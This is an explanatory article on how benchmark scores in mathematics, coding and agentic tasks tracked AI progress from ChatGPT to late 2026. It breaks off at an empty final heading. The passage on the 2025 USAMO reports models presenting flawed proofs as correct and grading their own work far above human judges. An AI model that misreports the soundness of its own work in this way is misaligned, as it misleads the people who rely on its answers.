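# The pace of AI progress since ChatGPT, measured by benchmarks in mathematics, coding and agentic tasks

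## What benchmarks measure, and where models stood when ChatGPT was launched

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write natural language. According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), ChatGPT soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history.

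Researchers use benchmarks to measure what such models can do and compare them with one another and over time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of mathematics problems or programming exercises, where a computer can check the result. Since 2023 researchers have added many that test agents, which are models that take many steps with tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, to finish a task. The frontier is the best score that any released model has reached by a given date, and the pace of progress is how fast the frontier moves.

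### How a score comes about

The simplest benchmarks consist of questions with one correct answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. A tester shows the model a problem, usually after a few solved examples, and the model writes out a solution that ends in a clearly marked answer. A program compares that answer with the key. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested Google's mathematical model Minerva on MATH, using an algebra library for the comparison so that 1/√3 and √3/3 counted as the same number. They did not grade the working, so a model that reached the right number by faulty reasoning got full marks. They also put together a test of undergraduate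 problems, which left out proofs, since the library could not check them.

For programming exercises, testers run the model's code against unit tests, small programs that check whether the code returns the right output. Where no program can judge the result, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes two substitutes: a second language model that grades against a written rubric, and human experts, who are slow and expensive.

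A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Minerva's largest version solved 33.6% of MATH with one answer per problem. When Lewkowycz and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem and kept the most common one, the score rose to 50.3%, because wrong answers vary more than correct ones. A more lenient rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and a stricter one, pass^k, requires all k to succeed. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials has a 42% chance of succeeding in three out of three (0.75³). By the same arithmetic, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (1 − 0.25³).

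Prompting can matter even more. Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping and budgeting that brings out a model's best performance, and *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) shows how much it can change a score. The paper gives results for text-davinci-003, a member of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with a plain prompt, 56.1% with examples that spelled out the reasoning, 67.0% with more elaborate examples, and 78.1% with a vote over 40 answers, all without retraining. Two papers can therefore report very different scores for the same model and both be right. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI warns in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that non-standard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable, and that independent testers have sometimes obtained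 lower scores than the developers reported.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates strong models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy to law. Random guessing earns 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Top scores then rose more slowly, to 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

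Faulty questions lower the ceiling of other tests too, but the effect is easy to overstate. Stanford HAI gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, but the accompanying chart plots "Precision@50", the share of truly faulty questions among the 50 that a statistical filter ranked as most suspect. The rate for the whole test must be much lower, because GPT-4 was already getting about 95% of GSM8K right in 2023.

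Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, pushes scores up instead, because a model that has seen a question before may recall the answer rather than work it out. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, searched the training data for 50-character strings from each exam question, rescored each exam without the questions they found, and reported the lower of the two scores. This kind of search misses reworded questions, and outsiders could not repeat it because OpenAI did not release the data. In a small independent check, *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on a university exam, level with the average student and 3.5 points above ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. This improvement was smaller than OpenAI's own exam results might have suggested, but one exam is not enough to tell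 whether contamination explains the difference.

### The scores of late 2022

ChatGPT's release is a slightly late starting point for measuring progress, because the GPT-3.5 model behind it had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI's launch post gave no benchmark scores. Achiam and colleagues published scores in March 2023, when they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5; for the exams, they ran a standard version of ChatGPT. The table gives their figures, except for the MATH score, which comes from *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

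| Test | Tasks | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 57.1% |
| MATH | Competition problems with known answers | 34.1% |
| AMC 12 | A US high-school mathematics contest | 30 of 150 points |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 48.1% |
| LeetCode, easy | Programming puzzles | 12 of 41 |
| LeetCode, hard | Programming puzzles | 0 of 45 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | Rating of 260, below the 5th percentile |

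GPT-3.5 could write a short function from a description about half the time, but it was almost useless in programming contests. In mathematics, it solved most school word problems and failed most competition problems. Its MATH score slightly overstates the ability of the November 2022 model, because it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version available to developers from early 2023. Lewkowycz and colleagues had measured a score of 19.1% on MATH for davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model in June 2022.

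ChatGPT did not set the record in mathematics, and scores had begun to rise rapidly before its launch. In March 2021 the largest GPT-3 model answered 5.2% of MATH problems correctly, and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* described accuracy as "increasing very slowly". The best published score was still 6.9% in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's launch, when a research model called Minerva raised it to 50.3%. Minerva matched GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with a single answer per problem and easily passed it with a vote among several answers.

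### Agents

Agents have no comparable baseline from ChatGPT's launch, so the earliest usable score is usually the one published with the benchmark itself, in 2023 or later. Some tests of multi-step action predate ChatGPT, but researchers had designed many of them for a different kind of program. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) describes early web benchmarks made of synthetic pages, for agents that learned by trial and error in a controlled setting. AgentBench, which tested language models in eight environments in 2023, was among the first of its kind, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). In October 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) still called the evaluation of language models as agents "in its infancy". The field then grew quickly, and *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a non-exhaustive list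 of 44 papers on agent benchmarks from the three years to February 2026.

Agent scores also depend on more than the model. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and runs the next step. Anthropic points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. The grader commonly checks the outcome after the last step, such as whether a flight the agent says it booked appears in the reservation database. Mistakes can compound over a long run, and so can small differences in computing setup. In another engineering post, Anthropic reported that computing resources alone moved the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, by 6 percentage points between the most and the least generous setup. A lead of two or three points on such a leaderboard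 may therefore reflect the setup rather than the models.

### The model generations

A handful of releases mark the stages between late 2022 and late 2026:

- GPT-3.5, the family behind ChatGPT, reached the general public on 30 November 2022.
- GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, the date given in *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023).
- The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came in September 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o1. The full o1 followed in December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. These models use far more inference compute, the computation spent while a model answers, than their predecessors did.
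- GPT-5 came out in August 2025.
- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November.
- OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, as Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported.

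Reasoning models came from a change in training that favoured mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, so developers need a way to decide which outputs are good. For ChatGPT, people ranked alternative replies, and a second model learned to predict their rankings and supplied the reward. OpenAI conceded that this process had "no source of truth", so people could prefer a fluent wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the alternative, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where correctness matters, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer or runs each piece of code against its tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 in this way, comparing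 groups of outputs against predefined rules, and Stanford HAI notes that the method required no labelled data for the reasoning itself. It does require tasks that a machine can check, which are also the easiest to use in benchmarks. Developers could therefore improve models most easily in the subjects where progress was easiest to measure.

### The logistic curve and log-odds

Percentages are an awkward ruler for all this. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its failures, while one that goes from 89% to 99% has removed ten-elevenths of them, yet both have gained ten percentage points. Log-odds stretch the scale near its ends. The odds of success are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

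log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The logistic curve runs the formula backwards and turns log-odds, x, into a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As x rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the score rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. Each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7, but the gains shrink from 23 points to 15 to 7. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so x values of −3, −2 and −1 give 5%, 12% and 27%. This makes the curve S-shaped. It is flat where tasks are far too hard for a model, steep where they are about as hard as it can manage, and flat again where they are easy. Two measures that combine tasks of very different difficulty use this curve. METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score.

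Log-odds on MMLU rose by 2.1 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 0.16 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Part of that slowdown comes from errors in the answer key. If those errors limit legitimate scores to 93%, log-odds cannot exceed about 2.6, and GPT-4.1 had already reached 2.2.

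## Mathematics with known answers: GSM8K, MATH, AIME and the Olympiad

School and competition mathematics ranges from word problems for twelve-year-olds to proofs that most of the world's best students cannot complete. In October 2021 the largest GPT-3 model got most of the word problems wrong when it had one attempt at each. In July 2026 two AI systems earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

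### School word problems: GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by people, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person gets (six). Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

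After further training on GSM8K's practice problems, GPT-3 solved about a third of the test. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a written solution had reached the right answer. GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the one the verifier ranked highest counted as its answer. This raised the score to about 55%, about the same gain as making the model 30 times larger. Writing out the steps also helped, as a smaller GPT-3 model fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to give the answer straight away.

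Cobbe and colleagues also extrapolated from the scores of models of different sizes. They estimated that without the verifier, a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of the test, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. They called the estimate naive, and it soon proved far too high. By June 2022 Minerva had reached 78.5% with 540 billion parameters and a vote among its answers, and OpenAI reported 92.0% for GPT-4 in March 2023. In December 2023 *TinyGSM* (2023) reported passing 80% with two models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one to write solutions and one to check them. The small models had learned from problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, so part of their skill came from a larger model. Cobbe and colleagues had assumed that only size would change, but prompting and training data changed too.

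In June 2024, Anthropic reported a score of 96.4% on GSM8K for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that just under 2% of the benchmark's problems contain serious errors, which leaves very little room for higher scores.

### Testing for memorised answers: GSM1k

GSM8K has been online since 2021, so some of this progress could have come from models memorizing its problems. OpenAI also included some of the practice problems from GSM8K and MATH in GPT-4's training data. That is legitimate because the test problems are separate, but it gave the model practice in the same kind of question.

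Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked whether models had memorised GSM8K by having people write a new set of similar problems. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers disagreed. After a further audit, the team selected problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The remaining 1,205 of 2,108 problems became GSM1k, which the team kept private.

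A lower score on the new test would mean little if the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the odd one out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two old models, trained before GSM8K could have entered their data, did about equally well on both sets.

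Among the newer models, accuracy fell by up to 8% on the fresh problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it, but the relationship explained only about a third of the variation.

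Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone, and inferred that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination raised some models' scores by a few points, but it cannot explain the rise from GPT-3.5's 57% to the 95% reached in 2023 and 2024.

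### Competition problems and the forecasts for MATH

MATH is much harder. One easy problem is to count the different pairs of marbles that can be chosen from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is seven). A harder one is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions to x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1 (the answer is (1 − √2)/2). *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reports a small trial in which university students had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. One student who disliked mathematics solved 8, while a three-time Olympiad gold medallist solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

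The language models in the same paper did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering, the opposite of what Cobbe and colleagues found on GSM8K later that year. The paper also extrapolated from model size that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%, and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

Professional forecasters were more optimistic. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of MATH's creators, commissioned a forecasting contest on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to be 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out just before the first deadline, nearly reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, had predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.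 In July 2025 Wei, by then at OpenAI, announced a gold-medal score at the Olympiad.

Minerva was larger than the models in the original MATH paper and had trained on many web pages and scientific papers containing mathematics. It also wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common answer from repeated attempts at each problem. This fits the paper's claim that size alone would not be enough, but the other improvements came far sooner than almost anyone had expected.

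### AIME and the first reasoning models

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is an annual three-hour contest of 15 problems for students who do well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it and guessing hardly helps. The first problem of 2025 asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, whose sum is 70.

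Reasoning models made their largest early gain in competition mathematics. When OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, it reported that GPT-4o, its leading model until then, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem, while the preview version of o1 solved 45% and the full version 74%. The odds of success (the ratio of correct to incorrect answers) rose about 21-fold between GPT-4o's release in May and the end of the year.

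MATH shows the change in pace more clearly than GSM8K because its scores had been rising for longer. With one answer per problem and no tools, Minerva scored 33.6% in June 2022, GPT-4 42.5% in March 2023, GPT-4o 76.6% in May 2024 and the full o1 94.8%. In log-odds, scores rose by about 0.5 a year from Minerva to GPT-4, 1.3 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 2.9 a year from GPT-4o to o1. The last figure is the least certain, because o1 was scored on a subset of 500 problems and OpenAI's comparison with o1 put GPT-4o at only 60.3%, which would make the jump larger still. Progress was already speeding up before reasoning models arrived, and it sped up again when they did. GSM8K scores barely reflected their arrival because they were already close to the maximum.

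The table shows leading published scores, most of them from the developers. Several of the early ones depend on a vote among many answers.

| Date | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 55%, GPT-3 with a verifier | 6.9%, GPT-2 | – |
| November 2022 | 78.5%, Minerva | 50.3%, Minerva | – |
| End of 2023 | 95.5%, GPT-4 | 53.9%, GPT-4; 84.3% when it could run code | – |
| End of 2024 | 96.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8%, o1 (500 problems) | 74%, o1 (2024 contest) |
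| End of 2025 | – | 97.3%, DeepSeek-R1 (500 problems) | 100%, GPT-5.2 (2025 contest) |

AIME scores therefore rose from 12% to GPT-5.2's 100% in about 19 months, leaving later models no room to improve. The 2025 problems had been public for ten months by then, so contamination is again a concern. *MathArena* (2025) avoids most contamination by testing models on contests as soon as the problems are released. It tested more than 50 models across seven contests and found that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the top 1% of human participants.

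The remaining weakness in 2025 was consistency. The research organisation Epoch AI sorted contest problems by difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10 and found that several models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5. The best score at level 6 was GPT-5's 69%, but GPT-5 solved every problem at that level at least once in four attempts.

### Right answers and sound proofs

A model can reach a correct number through a bad argument, and in the spring of 2025 Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues showed how much this mattered. For *Proof or Bluff* (2025), they gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full written proofs. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so contamination was hardly possible, and added others over the following weeks. Each of the 11 models tried every problem four times. Four judges with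 Olympiad experience marked the solutions, two judges to each, out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models stayed below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions was perfect. One of the seven, o3-mini, averaged 0.9 points, about 2%, although OpenAI had reported 87% for it on the 2024 AIME.

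USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, which explains part of the gap, but the judges' notes suggest that much of it came from the need for proof. The models' arithmetic was mostly good, but their logic was often flawed. They skipped essential steps as "trivial", or checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. These shortcuts work well when only the final number counts. Petrov and colleagues traced some of these errors to training that rewards a final answer in a marked box. One problem asked for every k such that, in every row of Pascal's triangle, the average of the kth powers of the numbers is a whole number. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even k qualify, then put only the number 2 in the box.

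The models also almost always presented their solutions as correct, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. Using other models to catch the errors was unreliable too. Even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded its own proofs 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human judges.

This weakness had largely disappeared within a year. Enterprise DNA reported that on the USAMO of March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or 40 of 42 points, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 47%. *MathArena* ran this evaluation with a jury of three models as graders, to offset models' tendency to favour their own work. Model graders may still be more lenient than the human judges of 2025, but this is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 30% to 95%.

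### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, or IMO, is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems, three per session, worth up to seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold. Problem 4 in 2024 starts from a triangle and its inscribed circle, adds several points and lines, and asks for a proof that two angles in the figure sum to 180°. Such problems are often hard because the solver has to find a useful extra point that the question does not mention.

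In an exchange in November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made well-known forecasts about whether an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal. Christiano gave it about an 8% chance by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave a chance above 16% that the capability would exist by the end of that year. Both thought it probably wouldn't happen, but it did in July 2025.

AI first came within a point of a gold medal a year earlier, when two specialised Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved four of the six problems, and that two eminent mathematicians marked the proofs by the IMO's rules. People first translated the problems by hand into formal language, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaGeometry 2, the system that handled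 geometry, solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. It added a point that made one angle a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles.

AlphaProof attempted the other problems in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. It had trained on millions of problems by searching for proofs step by step. Lean checked the results, and each verified proof improved the language model that guided the search. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on variations it generated of the contest problems. It solved the hardest problem that year, which only five students solved. But it needed up to three days for some problems, and Google DeepMind's systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

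At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that their model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. It explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them. Unlike the students, it was given a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach IMO questions. OpenAI's model worked under the same time limit without tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The company said that it had not built the model specifically for the IMO. An OpenAI researcher, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said that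 this model thought for hours, while o1 had thought for seconds.

IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. The official check covered only the proofs, and the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the systems used or whether people had intervened, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Even small hints can matter in such problems. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that including even the number 6 in a prompt for Problem 4 would have been cheating.

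Neither company had released its model at the time. Every model that *MathArena* tested on the same six problems scored below 40%, compared with 83% for the two unreleased systems. The best released models were thus still well short of gold in the month the gold results were announced.

In 2025, neither laboratory solved Problem 6, while five students earned full marks. AI systems matched the best students in July 2026. According to the AFP report in GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced scores of 42 out of 42, which 7 of the 666 human contestants also achieved. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. IMO president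 Gregor Dolinar congratulated Huawei on its perfect score in a statement printed in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026).

Huawei's entry was an agent built for the contest, as 钟 (2026) explains in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*. It turned the problems into a formal representation itself, which people had done for AlphaProof, and could use outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing. Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, entered a language model called dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that it was the lightest of a family of three and that the company promised to make it open source.

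Other models apparently did as well without being officially entered. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and wrote in a LinkedIn post cited by GMA that all four had scored 42.

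## Research-level mathematics: FrontierMath and open problems

Olympiad problems require ingenuity but little mathematics beyond school level. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark that also requires the specialised knowledge of working mathematicians. None of the models Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems. By September 2026 the best model had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest part of the benchmark, and attention had moved to problems that nobody had solved.

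### How FrontierMath works

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) built the *FrontierMath* benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that it could not be in a model's training data. Each answer had to be one that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, and that had less than a 1% chance of being guessed without doing the mathematics. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the hardest problems and thought they were at a different level from Olympiad problems.

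Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20, an estimate that later proved far too low.

As on AIME, only the final answer counts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model reasons at length, can run Python code, and submits a short program that returns its answer. It may use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Epoch raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it.

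The benchmark grew to 350 problems in four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 of them and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Epoch added the other 50 as Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote these as short research projects, and Epoch suggested that some might stay "unsolved by AI for decades". Epoch published 12 of the 350 problems as examples and tests models on the rest.

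### OpenAI's funding and the o3 score

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after Epoch's announcement, OpenAI said that its unreleased reasoning model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public around the same time.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew wide attention to the arrangement, and Epoch AI gave its account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions of all but a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but its contract barred it from naming OpenAI as its sponsor without permission. It got permission shortly before the o3 announcement, and conceded that it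 should have been more open with contributors.

A developer that holds the answers could train a model on them or use them to choose between versions of a model. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader replied under the forum post that Epoch should get this in writing. The holdout set was meant to settle such doubts, but Epoch was still finishing it when it published its clarification, so Epoch could not have used the set to check the December score.

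After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test, in which the model scored about 10%. No model reached OpenAI's figure for some time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that in September 2025 GPT-5 led Epoch's standings with 24.83%, and o3 was fifth.

Epoch AI suggested that its results may have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a better scaffold, used more computation on each problem, or tested on different problems. OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch on 290. The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap, because 45 correct answers (a quarter of 180) would still be about 16% of 290 if the larger set contained the smaller one. None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have trained on the answers.

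Tier 4 later provided a small test of whether access helped. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 OpenAI had not seen. It solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the others. One would expect the reverse if OpenAI had trained on the solutions, but eight problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

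### From 2% to 98%

The table keeps Epoch's runs apart from OpenAI's.

| Date | Model | Problems | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | First version | Under 2% | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3, unreleased | 180 problems | About 25% | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, released | Tiers 1–3 | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Tier 4 | 6% | Epoch AI |
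| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3 | 25% | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tier 4 | 19% | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4 | 98% | OpenAI |

The o4-mini figure, from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, is three problems out of 48. Each problem is worth two percentage points, and Epoch put the standard error of Gemini 3 Pro's 19% at six points.

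Models could also solve many more problems occasionally than reliably. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, 57% of FrontierMath's problems had been solved at least once by at least one model, more than twice GPT-5's score in a single run.

The 48% score came from a Google system that uses several AI agents to work on a problem. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a blind test in which Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. But the system had no limit on model calls, whereas earlier models were tested under Epoch's token limit. Some of the improvement over Gemini 3 Pro therefore came from inference compute.

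In the same month Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the full review in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. In Tier 4 the faults affected 19 of 50 problems. If each fault prevented a correct solution from matching the stored answer, a perfect model could have scored only about 62% on the old version, and the AI co-mathematician's 23 correct answers already covered about three-quarters of the sound problems. Models were closer to the highest achievable score in May 2026 than a score of 48% suggests, and part of the later rise came from repairs to the test.

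OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model in September with a Tier 4 score of 98%. The Next Web (2026) gives a more exact figure of 97.6%, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after the corrections. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, but on 12 September Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. It had taken 14 months to solve problems that might have lasted decades.

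### Tests made of unsolved problems

In January 2026, Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved math problems, because a benchmark of solved problems cannot be harder than what its authors can solve.

Some mathematical objects are hard to find but easy to recognise, so a computer can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The number of possible grids is enormous, but a computer can check a proposed one almost at once. Epoch commissioned a checking program for each problem and graded the problems by importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines the top grade, "Breakthrough", as a result that the median mathematician would want to hear about even if it came from another field.

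In August 2026 Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited the solution to three people and the company's model Claude. Another team used AI to help solve a problem about a symmetry group called M23, and one of its members said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch counted this as a human solution. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabelled several earlier results.

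The collection also kept changing. Epoch AI expanded it to 50 problems in July 2026 and removed some whose verifiers might have missed a correct answer. It dropped others, including one with an AI-generated solution, because it decided they had not been important enough. These revisions improve the collection, but percentages from March and September would come from different tests. The highest achievable score is also unclear, because Epoch estimated that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form.

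### The proofs of autumn 2026

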